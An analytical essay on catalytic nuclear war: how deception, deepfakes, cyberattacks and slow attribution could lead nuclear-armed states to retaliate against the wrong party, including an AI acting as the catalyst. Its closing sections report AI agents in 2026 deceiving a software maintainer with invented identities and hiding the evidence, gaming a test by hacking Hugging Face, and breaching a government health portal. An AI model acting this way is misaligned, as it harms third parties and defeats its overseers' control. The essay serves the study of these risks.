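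The channel could help most if one country's AI system attacked the other country without its own government's knowledge. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government could assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents. Without those reports, a government might first learn of an attack from the country that was attacked.

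Even a prompt warning may not be convincing, because a government that had ordered a cyberattack could also claim that an escaped AI had carried it out. To be believed, an innocent government would have to hand over records that a guilty one would find hard to invent, and these might contain commercial or military secrets. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis begins. Regular contact would at least let their technical staff agree in advance which records each would want to see.

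### How AI changes the evidence

Research published in 2025 suggests that most people are poor at recognising AI fakes. Microsoft researchers collected about 287,000 judgements from 12,500 people who took an online quiz of real and AI-made pictures. The participants were right 62 per cent of the time, not much better than guessing. In a study of voices by Sarah Barrington and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, listeners judged a cloned voice and its original to be the same person about 80 per cent of the time, and recognised a cloned voice as artificial only about 60 per cent of the time.

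Detection software often does better in the laboratory than on material from the internet. Nuria Alina Chandra and colleagues tested detectors on deepfakes that had circulated in 2024. The freely available detectors scored 45 to 50 per cent lower on a standard measure of accuracy than they had on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic experts. The fakes in these studies came from older software than forgers can use now, so the scores may overstate how well detectors would do today.

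Even a good detector would flag some genuine videos as fake. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine videos, and that 100 of 1,000 videos from a crisis are fake. It would flag 95 fakes and 45 genuine videos, so about a third of the flagged videos would be real. An analyst who discarded every flagged video might lose the one recording that cleared the accused country.

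AI can also produce fake satellite images. In 2021 Bo Zhao and colleagues at the University of Washington made images of a neighbourhood in Tacoma look as if they showed parts of Seattle or Beijing. Such a fake would be more likely to mislead people on social media than a major power with its own satellites. A smaller state can get the original image from the company that supposedly took it, or compare it with one from another company. This takes time, which a government that expects an attack within minutes may not have.

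Provenance standards help honest people prove where a picture came from, rather than trying to spot every fake. Companies such as Adobe and Microsoft back the best-known standard, C2PA. A camera that uses it calculates a short code from the image and signs the code with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If someone alters the picture afterwards, the code no longer matches it.

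A signed record of an image's origin could help expose the most common fakes of May 2025, old footage with new captions, because it can include the original date. But most genuine pictures have no signature, so a missing one proves little, and websites often remove the record. In 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with such a record to eight platforms, and only one told viewers anything about its origin. That year Nikon also cancelled its cameras' certificates after a flaw allowed a camera to sign an image it should not have. A signature also cannot show whether the scene in front of the camera was staged, so a video of the corpses in the fake attack on the Horlivka road could still have carried a valid signature.

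As fakes improve, genuine evidence also becomes easier to dismiss as fake. At the end of 2018 Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, was recovering abroad from a stroke. He looked so stiff in his New Year address that a political rival called the video a deepfake, though later analysis found no clear sign of manipulation. A week after the address, soldiers attempted a coup, which failed. They did not claim that the video was fake, but cited it as a sign that Bongo was unfit to govern. The episode shows that a genuine recording can fail to settle doubts about a leader.

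In experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues found that politicians who falsely dismissed a real scandal as misinformation kept more support when voters had read about it, but not when they had seen it on video. The experiments came before convincing AI videos were common, so false denials of video evidence may work better today. Doubt about real video could harm a state accused of a provocation more than the original fake does, because its best proof of innocence may be a recording.

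### Whom the evidence convinces

Novaya Gazeta Europe's *IAEA does not find evidence of ‘dirty bombs’ in Ukraine* (2022) reports that Russia rejected the IAEA's conclusion about the dirty bomb, but that on 17 November 2022 the agency's board of member governments adopted a resolution welcoming it. Russia and China voted against. Third countries had less at stake and could let the inspectors settle the matter, whereas Russia would have had to admit that its own accusation was false if it accepted the conclusion.

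The same thing had happened on a larger scale before the Iraq war. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director told the Security Council that documents that supposedly showed Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries. Several governments on the Council already opposed an invasion, and the finding strengthened their case. The United States invaded 13 days later. The documents were only a small part of its argument for war, so exposing them left the rest in place.

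Third countries can still refuse to provide bases or weapons, and a patron can threaten to withdraw its support if its ally retaliates against the wrong country. This pressure takes longer than persuading the ally's leaders directly, and it works only if they need the help.

Leaders deceived by a third party may be less stubborn than these cases suggest. Russia had made the dirty-bomb accusation itself, and the Bush administration had been preparing for war in Iraq for months. A deceived government has less to hide and may have much to lose from a mistaken war. In November 2022 Poland distrusted Russia as much as almost any country did, but within a day of the explosion in Przewodów its president said the missile was probably Ukrainian.

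## Why do most provocations bring conventional rather than nuclear retaliation?

If nobody exposes a provocation in time, the victim's leaders still have to decide how to retaliate. No leader of a nuclear-armed state has chosen nuclear retaliation since 1945, although enemies have killed thousands of people in these states and destroyed bombers built to carry nuclear weapons. The fifth link, the step from retaliation to nuclear use, therefore has no precedent.

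### Eight attacks on nuclear-armed states

| Attack | Whom the victim blamed | Military reply | Time to reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambush of Soviet border guards, March 1969 | China (nuclear-armed) | Artillery and rocket fire | 13 days |
| Attack on Israeli forces, October 1973 | Egypt and Syria | Ground and air counter-offensives | Hours |
| Attack on India's parliament, December 2001 | Groups in Pakistan (nuclear-armed) | Mobilisation without strikes | Days |
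| Attack on Mumbai, November 2008 | Groups in Pakistan | None | None |
| Attack on an Indian army base at Uri, September 2016 | Groups in Pakistan | Ground raids into Pakistani-administered Kashmir | 11 days |
| Bombing at Pulwama, February 2019 | Groups in Pakistan | Air strike | 12 days |
| Massacre at Pahalgam, April 2025 | Pakistan | Missile and air strikes | 15 days |
| Drone attack on Russian bombers, June 2025 | Ukraine | Large missile and drone attack | 5 days |

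The 1969 fighting began on Zhenbao, a small disputed island in the Ussuri river, where Chinese troops ambushed and killed about 30 Soviet border guards on 2 March. Soviet forces bombarded the island on 15 March. After another clash in August, Soviet officials began to hint that they might attack China's nuclear installations, and a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react. China's leaders were worried enough to leave Beijing in October and put their forces on alert. But the two premiers had already met in September, and border talks opened on 20 October. The nuclear danger was greatest months after the ambush, following several conventional clashes.

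India's replies have become more forceful. It did not strike after the 2008 Mumbai attack. Shivshankar Menon, then its foreign secretary, later wrote that he had urged visible retaliation but had come to think restraint was right. In 2016 Indian commandos raided camps near the line that divides Kashmir. The 2019 air strike reached beyond Kashmir, and in 2025 India attacked Pakistani air bases.

The Ukrainian raid came closest to testing a published nuclear threshold. Russian policy allows nuclear use if an attack on critical military sites would disrupt the country's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched drones from lorries near air bases deep inside Russia. It claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed half of them. President Vladimir Putin told Donald Trump that he would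 have to respond, and on the night of 5–6 June Russia fired about 450 conventionally armed drones and missiles at Ukraine.

Russia still had its missiles in silos and submarines, so the raid on its bombers hardly affected its ability to retaliate. Russia had also been using those bombers to fire conventional cruise missiles at Ukraine, which made them a normal target in a war already in its fourth year. The same raid by an unknown attacker in peacetime would have been more alarming.

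### Five reasons to hold back

Fear of a nuclear reply is the most obvious reason for restraint. In 1969 China had at most a few dozen nuclear weapons, far fewer than the Soviet Union, but Soviet leaders could not be sure of destroying them all. The same fear restrains India and Pakistan.

Fear of nuclear retaliation can't be the whole explanation, because Egypt, Syria and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons. Neither did Argentina when it invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory, in 1982, and Britain recaptured them with conventional forces. Egypt at least had a nuclear-armed patron in the Soviet Union. Ukraine had nuclear-armed supporters too, but none had promised to use nuclear weapons on its behalf.

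In most of these cases, the victim also had conventional forces that suited the task better. Destroying a few militant camps, for example, did not require a nuclear bomb. Pool thought such practical calculations restrained governments more than moral scruples did. The 1973 war gives this view some support. Moshe Dayan apparently raised the nuclear option while Israel's counterattacks were failing, but once the army had recovered, Israel could win without it.

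Governments also want a reply that looks proportionate. International law requires self-defence to be proportionate, and allies are more likely to support a limited strike. By limiting its strike, a government can also signal to the other side that the fight can stop there. On 7 May 2025 India described its opening strikes as measured and non-escalatory, and said it had not hit any Pakistani military facilities. The fighting can still escalate, since each side may answer a little more strongly than the last blow and still regard its reply as proportionate.

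Time also helps keep retaliation conventional. In the two weeks or so before each Indian strike, officials could compare targets, foreign diplomats could visit or call, and the army could prepare a more deliberate response.

The remaining explanation is the nuclear taboo, a widely shared belief that using nuclear weapons is wrong whatever the military advantage. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald developed the idea, partly to explain why the United States had not used them since 1945 against enemies that had none. Leaders bound by a strong taboo hardly consider using nuclear weapons, while leaders who are merely prudent decide against it because they expect the harm to outweigh the benefit, and they might decide differently if that balance changed.

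These explanations are hard to separate using the historical record, because most of them predict the same choice in each case. Pool mentions an exception from 1945, when the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan to avoid an invasion that was expected to kill many American soldiers. Japan could no longer retaliate effectively, and the nuclear taboo had not yet formed. Several researchers have studied whether Americans would now support using nuclear weapons for a similar reason.

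### What Americans tell survey researchers

Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, asked Americans to choose between a conventional and a nuclear strike on a hypothetical al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed, about half did. *Atomic Aversion* concluded that the public had only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and cared mainly about whether they worked.

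*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) recreated the choice the United States faced in 1945 in a July 2015 survey of Americans. The sample was 620 people, according to Truthout's *Survey Reveals Public Support for Nuclear Strikes*. Respondents read an invented news story in which Iran attacks an American warship and Congress declares war. The president can either send troops to Tehran, in which case 20,000 Americans will die, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city.

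Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017) reports that about 60 per cent of respondents approved of a nuclear bomb that would kill 2 million Iranian civilians. Approval was also 60 per cent when the bomb would kill 100,000, according to the summary of a talk that Sagan gave under the article's title. More respondents, 67 per cent, preferred a conventional bombing that would kill 100,000 civilians. Respondents therefore objected less to killing civilians than defenders of the nuclear taboo might expect, but some did seem to mind the nuclear weapon itself.

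In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,957 adults in autumn 2024, aiming for equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. They varied the number of American soldiers who would die if the ground war continued and asked which option people preferred, a stricter test than asking whether they would approve.

| American deaths expected if the ground war continued | Preferred a bomb killing 100,000 | Preferred a bomb killing 2 million |
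|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 13.8 per cent | 14.8 per cent |
| 40,000 | 50 per cent | 35.9 per cent |

Even when only 100 American soldiers were at risk, more than a fifth of respondents preferred a nuclear strike. With the larger bomb, the strike would have killed 20,000 civilians for each soldier saved. People with punitive views on domestic matters, such as support for the death penalty, were almost five times as likely to prefer one as those with the least punitive views.

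Support for a nuclear strike also depended on which options respondents saw. Some first chose between the ground war and the larger bomb. Adding the smaller bomb as a third option raised their overall support for a nuclear strike. But for those who had first seen only the smaller bomb, adding the larger one barely changed total support, which went from 31.6 to 32.2 per cent. An adviser may make a terrible option look acceptable to a leader by presenting it beside a slightly worse one, though the effect was inconsistent even in this survey.

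Sagan and Valentino concluded from these results that public opinion was unlikely to seriously constrain a president in wartime. But a public that would tolerate nuclear use does not necessarily demand it, and a leader might hold back for reasons that have little to do with the next election.

The surveys also leave out the strongest of those reasons, the fear of a nuclear reply. Iran had no nuclear weapons in the scenario, and the owners of the Syrian laboratory did not yet have any. A researcher writing in Lawfare found 37 to 54 per cent support for nuclear use in experiments in the United States and India, even when a foreign country carried it out, but none of the targets had nuclear weapons. In a catalytic war, both sides have nuclear weapons. The surveys suggest that the taboo alone might not restrain a leader, but they don't show what people would choose if the reply might destroy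 their own city.

Gelpi and Assaf (2020) criticise this kind of research for using fictitious scenarios without real political stakes. Their own experiment, run before the 2016 presidential election, used Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons. This tied the question to a choice voters were about to make, though they were choosing a candidate rather than deciding whether to launch a strike.

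### What players do in war games

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a game about a crisis between two nuclear-armed states. Teams of four to six people acted as a country's cabinet, chose roles such as head of state and defence minister, and wrote a plan. In total, 580 players in 115 teams took part, in places including the US Naval War College, Stanford, Norway and Thailand.

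Each team faced a neighbour of equal strength. In the opening scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and claimed it. In the later one, the neighbour invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and was considering using them first. The researchers also varied whether a team's nuclear command system was vulnerable to hacking, and whether the team could hack the neighbour's. Such a hack would probably succeed and would stop the victim from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown time.

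| Teams that chose to | Uprising | Invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Put nuclear forces on alert | 33 per cent | 81 per cent |
| Use nuclear weapons | None | 9 per cent |

No team used nuclear weapons unless it could hack the neighbour, and many players whose own system was vulnerable said this made them more cautious. Many strategists had expected the opposite, that a government afraid of losing control of its weapons would use them early. The most aggressive teams were those that could hack the neighbour and were not vulnerable themselves. In the invasion scenario, 21 per cent of these teams used nuclear weapons, compared with 11 per cent of teams that had both the hacking tool and the vulnerability.

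Overconfidence seems to have been the problem. Both groups with the hacking tool used it in more than 80 per cent of cases after the invasion, often to support attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces. Over 30 per cent of the teams without such a tool included one in their plans anyway.

This suggests that fear alone is less useful to a catalyst than Cold War strategists supposed. A government that doubts its weapons will work may become more careful. But some vulnerable teams responded by handing launch authority to lower commanders or automatic systems, and one team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons for a successful attack on the command system. Commanders with such orders would not need to find out who had attacked, and might fire on the wrong country.

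The neighbour invaded openly, so players knew from the start who their enemy was. The game is therefore evidence about the last link, not about whether leaders would detect a hidden third party. The percentages also rest on a handful of teams, because nuclear use was rare.

### How well do volunteers stand in for leaders?

Leaders may not think very differently from people who answer online surveys, even though they have advisers, secret information and families who could be killed in a nuclear attack. Survey respondents have only minutes to think and nothing at stake. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared 162 experimental treatments that researchers had tried on both political elites and ordinary people, and concluded in 2022 that his colleagues had overstated the gap between the two groups. However, few people in any of these samples had ever been close to a decision to launch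 nuclear weapons.

War-game players are closer to real decision-makers. More than half of those in the hacking study had at least 15 years of professional experience, although only 16 per cent claimed nuclear expertise. CSIS, a Washington think tank, used players with ten or more years in national security for *Algorithmic Stability*, a set of crisis games held in 2023. But the hacking game lasted about three hours, and its teams had no live opponent to respond to their moves.

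Playing in groups may also have made the results more peaceful. One player reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive for pushing to use nuclear arsenal". By contrast, an American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement, although advisers can argue against it and an officer can refuse an illegal order.

War games with real officials have shown both restraint and escalation. The political scientist Reid Pauly examined American government games from 1958 to 1972 and found that the players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. In June 1983 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, took part in Proud Prophet, a secret Pentagon game that tested actual American war plans. According to the scholar Paul Bracken, a conventional war in Europe escalated until it killed half a billion people. The result was alarming enough to discourage some of the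 strategies the players had tried.

### The stability–instability paradox

If nuclear weapons make leaders fear a large war, they may also make a small one look safe. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder described this idea, now called the stability–instability paradox, in 1965. Two nuclear-armed rivals should rarely fight a major war, because either might resort to nuclear weapons. For the same reason, each may expect the other to tolerate a raid, a border clash or support for insurgents.

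The paradox predicts few large wars and more small ones, and South Asia fits this fairly well. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. A year later, Pakistani soldiers crossed the dividing line in Kashmir and occupied heights near Kargil. India drove them back in a war that killed many hundreds of soldiers, but kept its aircraft and troops on its side of the line.

The statistical evidence is less conclusive. In 2009 Robert Rauchhaus found that two nuclear-armed states were much less likely to fight a war with each other than other pairs of states, but more likely to have smaller conflicts. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller reanalysed the question in 2015 and found no significant effect on wars or smaller conflicts. They also pointed out that the earlier results implied that the risk of war fell by a factor of millions. So few pairs of nuclear-armed states exist that the result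 can depend on the choice of method.

For a catalyst, the paradox has opposite effects on the last two links. Leaders who trust that the rival will not use nuclear weapons may feel free to retaliate, which helps the catalyst start a fight. The same belief, if correct, keeps the fight small.

The expectation that retaliation will stay conventional may not be correct. Leaders on both sides hold back from a large war because they think it could become nuclear. If they grow confident that it won't, they have less reason to keep the fighting limited, and they may cross the other side's nuclear threshold before they know where it is.

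### Why the record is not very reassuring

Nearly every reason for restraint weakens as a conventional war gets worse. A losing army has fewer conventional options left, and a government that fears for its survival will care less about proportion and may have much less time. Pool imagined a losing side firing a few small nuclear weapons, or just showing that it had them, to force a settlement. The enemy might then give up its gains, or it might reply with nuclear weapons of its own.

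Pakistan has never published a full nuclear doctrine and refuses to promise that it won't use nuclear weapons first. Around the beginning of 2002, General Khalid Kidwai, who ran its nuclear forces, told two Italian researchers that Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if the survival of the state was in question and India had conquered a large part of its territory, destroyed much of its army or air force, strangled its economy, or destabilised it from within. Pakistan has since developed the Nasr, a missile with a range of about 60 kilometres, to deter an advance by Indian tanks.

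India says it will never use nuclear weapons first, but that it will retaliate massively if anyone uses them against its territory or its forces anywhere. If both governments did what they have said, one small nuclear explosion over a column of Indian tanks inside Pakistan could lead to the destruction of cities.

On 10 May 2025, during fighting with Pakistan, India struck Nur Khan, an air base in Rawalpindi close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The Pakistani military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls those weapons, though the defence minister later denied that it had met. Pakistan may only have wanted to alarm Washington, but an Indian officer who saw the announcement couldn't have been sure of that.

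In November 2024, Russia broadened its published conditions for using nuclear weapons. It had previously allowed their use against a conventional attack that threatened the existence of the state. Now the attack need only pose a critical threat to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or its ally Belarus. Russia also allows nuclear use if it has reliable information about a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across its border. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review likewise said that a non-nuclear attack on nuclear forces, or on their command and warning systems, might justify a nuclear response.

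Governments have good reason to make these thresholds sound low, since the documents are meant to frighten. Russia did not use nuclear weapons after Ukraine invaded its Kursk region in August 2024 and held part of it for months, or after the bomber raid. A published threshold is therefore weak evidence of what a government will do, though it is better evidence of which losses the government worries about most.

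The record of attacks is also short. Even if one such attack in four led to nuclear use, eight in a row would still pass without it about one time in ten (0.75⁸). The true rate is surely far lower, because many smaller attacks on nuclear-armed states have also ended without nuclear use. But five of the eight cases in the table involve the same two countries, so the cases are hardly independent.

Survivorship bias is less of a problem here than for false alarms, because many people would have survived a single nuclear strike in Kashmir and could have reported it. That no such case exists is real evidence of restraint, at least in the kinds of conflict that have happened so far.

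### Beyond the first retaliation

In the invented case at the start, B has bombed C's naval base in response to the explosion A set off in the port. On Pool's reasoning, for this to become a nuclear war, one side would have to be losing so badly that using a nuclear weapon seemed likely to improve its position. A side might also use one if it feared that the enemy was about to.

Even small changes in states' willingness to keep escalating would greatly change the chance of nuclear use. Suppose that four more steps of escalation lie between the bombing of the base and nuclear use. If each step has a 30 per cent chance of following the one before, the chance of nuclear use is less than 1 in 100 (0.3⁴). If each has a 60 per cent chance, nuclear use is 16 times as likely, at about 1 in 8. These figures are invented, but they suggest why a catalyst would be far more likely to succeed between two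 states that were already close to a major war than between two that wanted a way out.

The original deception would matter less as the fighting went on. If investigators proved A's guilt after a week, B's leaders would have a reason to stop and C's would have an explanation for B's attack. But B's bombs would still have killed C's sailors, and each side would have losses that A had not inflicted. The proof would help most if both governments wanted to end the war and needed an excuse that their people would accept.

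A would also have to hope that outsiders did not intervene. American officials helped calm the crises between India and Pakistan in 1999, 2002, 2019 and 2025, and the serious fighting in 2025 lasted only four days. Mediators had to work quickly, and it helped that both governments were willing to talk to them.

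## What could an AI do as the third party without touching a launch system?

The strategists of 1960 mostly assumed that a catalyst would need a nuclear bomb, so they worried about which countries would build one next. Digital technology may have removed that requirement. In his 2021 article, Johnson argued that provoking a chain of retaliation between two nuclear powers was becoming a more accessible and plausible alternative to acquiring a nuclear weapon. His 2023 book, *AI and the Bomb*, includes a chapter on whether this is the new "Nth country problem". *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), an admiring review of the book in Arms Control Today, describes the worry that even if nuclear weapons spread no further, states and groups without them could use AI to exploit existing arsenals.

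### Johnson's three scenarios

Johnson's Modern War Institute article includes three invented scenarios. In the first, an armed group carries out a cyber operation against two rival states. Each blames the other, and one strikes first because it expects an attack. In the second, during a crisis, false reports spread online that one state is moving its mobile nuclear missile launchers. The other state can't tell whether the reports are true, but it attacks under pressure from its military. In the third, a state hires hackers to circulate a deepfake of a rival's commanders planning a surprise attack. The supposed target believes the deepfake and strikes. The rival then escalates quickly because it is afraid of losing its leaders and weapons.

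A catalyst that makes each side blame the other has two chances to provoke a war, since either state might strike. But B and C can discover the deception if they talk, because each will learn that the other has suffered a similar attack, which is hard to explain without a third party.

Johnson accepts that the second scenario could end harmlessly if software detected the fakes or the accused state reassured its rival through a private channel. His scenarios show how a provocation could work but not how likely it is, because he assumes that each step leads to the next.

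He is probably right that AI makes deception easier, but creating the deception was seldom the main obstacle. The man who alarmed Pakistan in 2008 apparently needed only a mobile phone. Cold War strategists had stronger doubts about the later steps, such as whether leaders would go to war over an uncertain warning, and making fakes easier to produce does little to resolve those doubts.

Other writers on AI and nuclear weapons describe dangers that don't require a third party. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely to let machines decide on a launch, but that AI makes humans more likely to start a war through arms races, miscalculation and speed. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that existing AI could overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis.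 Johnson (2022), in *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War*, imagined a "flash war" over Taiwan that no third party planned, in which American and Chinese advisory systems each treated the other side's moves as a threat and recommended a stronger response. If these writers are right, two governments could end up fighting without a catalyst, and a catalyst could also provoke them more easily.

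### An AI acting for itself

People plan the provocation in all three of Johnson's scenarios. In September 2026 the nuclear weapons analyst Ankit Panda suggested that the AI itself might be the catalyst, an idea he said he had not seen elsewhere. Panda (2026), in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, also counts a third party as a catalyst if it worsens an existing crisis, which is easier than starting one.

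Whatever its motive, an AI would have some practical advantages over a human plotter. Investigators often expose human plots through informants, intercepted calls or careless accomplices. An AI might need no accomplices, and many copies of it could work at once.

However, an AI has to run on somebody's computers, which usually keep records. After the agent incidents of 2026, investigators used such records to reconstruct thousands of individual actions. They could reconstruct much less if an AI ran on machines that nobody monitored, though that wasn't the case in any of those incidents.

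### False information

False information mainly strengthens the first two links, the report and the belief in it. AI can produce convincing reports in large numbers, but old footage with new captions supplied most of the false reports during the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan. Better fakes would matter more if they reached leaders directly. Erin Dumbacher warned in *Foreign Affairs* that a deepfake could persuade the leader of a nuclear-armed state that an enemy was about to strike first. She pointed out that President Trump sees deepfakes on his phone and sometimes reposts them. His reposts are poor evidence that he believed the videos, but they show that fakes can reach a president without passing through an intelligence agency.

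A leader who sees a fake can still ask that agency about it. In Johnson's launcher scenario, a state with its own satellites could look for the launchers. Even a true report would prove little, because armies also move mobile launchers for training. A state without good satellites would have more trouble checking, especially if it feared losing its weapons within the hour.

Large numbers of fakes also make each one less convincing. Suppose, with invented figures, that reports of moving launchers appear before 80 per cent of real attacks and on 2 per cent of other occasions. A report is 40 times as likely when an attack is coming as when one isn't. If fakes then start to appear 40 per cent of the time, whether or not an attack is coming, at least one report, real or fake, will appear before 88 per cent of attacks and on about 41 per cent of other occasions. A report is now only about twice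 as likely when an attack is coming.

The first few fakes would be more credible because officials would still judge them by the old ratio of real to fake reports, not yet knowing how common fakes had become. After that, officials should give little weight to any such report, so a catalyst that relied on sending many fakes would make them less effective.

### Influence on officials

An AI that could talk to officials might influence what they believe, whom they blame and even whether they retaliate. A fake video can influence the decision to retaliate only indirectly. A smaller nuclear state might be an easier target because it has fewer analysts and satellites to check a claim. Its leaders might also try to involve a patron, which could bring a larger nuclear power into the crisis.

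The best evidence that AI can persuade people comes from experiments in Britain. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, an AI model or a human tried to persuade participants of a position on British policy. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters (four of them world champions) and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In a fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised donations by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

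The participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate, and inaccurate claims persuaded them about as much as accurate ones.

AI moved participants by about 13 points compared with a neutral conversation, and a shift of that size could matter in a crisis. In the earlier example, a government with vulnerable forces would strike first if it thought the chance of an attack was above 30 per cent. If its leaders had started at 20 per cent, a 13-point rise would take them past that threshold.

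That comparison favors the AI, because a minister deciding about war has far more at stake than someone taking a paid survey. The AI's advantage was also slightly smaller with people who knew more about the subject, and it seemed to come mostly from how much the AI wrote. The AI wrote about 294 words at a time, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. A busy official might not read long messages from a stranger.

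The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again five to ten months later. That would be a serious problem for a campaign to change an official's outlook over years, but it would matter much less in a crisis that lasted four days.

Hackenburg and colleagues note that identity checks could stop an AI from reaching the people it is meant to persuade, and that their participants did not know their partners. An official has colleagues he knows and trusts, and they can contradict what he has heard. An AI would probably have to impersonate one of them. Someone tried this with Marco Rubio's voice in 2025 and failed.

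In July 2026 an AI agent tried to manipulate a real person who had not agreed to take part in an experiment. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given agents a hacking challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent invented several online identities and used them to pressure the volunteer maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code.

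AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions across 10 runs. Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of an OpenAI model. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, but AISI had given them internet access and switched off some of the safety filters that public versions have. In some runs, a faulty instruction also made it look impossible to complete the task by permitted means. AISI doesn't know how far the agents believed they were in a fictional test.

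The case is good evidence that an agent can deceive strangers without being told to when that seems to help with its task. It is weaker evidence that the deception would work on a government, since it failed on a volunteer reviewing software. But AISI thought that in several instances the deception had come close to working, and that stopping it had depended on people being vigilant.

### Armed groups

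If an armed group carried out a massacre, the first step toward war would be a real event that nobody had to fake or be deceived into believing. The group's history could also steer blame toward a particular state, as Pakistan's past support for militants did after the Pahalgam attack. Of the four channels, this one has brought nuclear-armed states closest to war when humans have used it.

It is also the channel with the least evidence about AI. There is no publicly known case of an AI directing an armed group on its own account. Results from surveys and software projects don't transfer easily, because giving away part of a £1 bonus or approving code is very different from risking one's life.

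An AI that approached such a group would face some of the same suspicion as a police informer, because militants expect security services to contact them under false names. Militants also have leaders and aims of their own. They would still have to carry out the attack, and one of them might talk or the police might catch them.

A group might accept an AI's help with an attack it already wanted to carry out. This would add to an existing danger, and investigators might never notice the AI's role, because they would have correctly identified the attackers. But the group's own interests would still limit what it did, particularly if it relied on a state for shelter.

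### Cyber incidents and slow attribution

A cyberattack can be the first step toward a catalytic war. It can also lead the victim to blame the wrong party, because the victim may see the damage long before it knows who caused it. Three incidents involving AI agents in 2026 showed how long it can take to trace such an act. None of the agents is known to have been trying to provoke anyone.

| Incident | When the agents acted | When someone traced the act to its source |
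|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking challenge | 25–28 July | 28 July, by AISI |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 20 July, by OpenAI |
| Access to Australia's Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August, by OpenAI, which told Australia on 10 September |

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a test of their hacking skills (Forlini, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, 2026). The research institute METR investigated and found that roughly 700 agents took part (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). OpenAI later said that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged more than two months earlier (CyberScoop, *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*).

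On 16 July Hugging Face announced that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI then asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details it had found in an internal investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them. OpenAI realised only then that the attackers were its own agents.

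That was a week after the attack ended and 11 days after it began. India waited 12 days before it bombed Pakistan in 2019, so a government that waited as long would have had the answer just in time. But OpenAI had the agents' records, cooperated with the victim and was in the same country. A developer in a rival country might have refused to look, and its government might not have let it share what it found.

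In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the computer security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) asked readers to imagine that the agents had come from a Chinese company, which he thought "would be an international crisis". He may well be right, because even if investigators had correctly traced the attack to the company, they would still have had to establish whether Beijing had ordered it. A bomb made from stolen material would raise the same problem.

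The Medicare case took longer. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. On 10 September, almost 12 weeks after the breach, OpenAI emailed Services Australia's address for tips from the public. Staff saw the message the next day and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September.

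OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the company's delay and said the investigation would also look at why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

An attack can be catalytic only if the victim notices it and blames the wrong party. The Medicare breach went unnoticed for 12 weeks and couldn't have provoked anyone during that time, so the Hugging Face attack is closer to the dangerous case. The Medicare breach is better evidence of how little a government may know about what AI agents are doing on its networks, and of how slowly a warning can travel even when the company responsible sends one.

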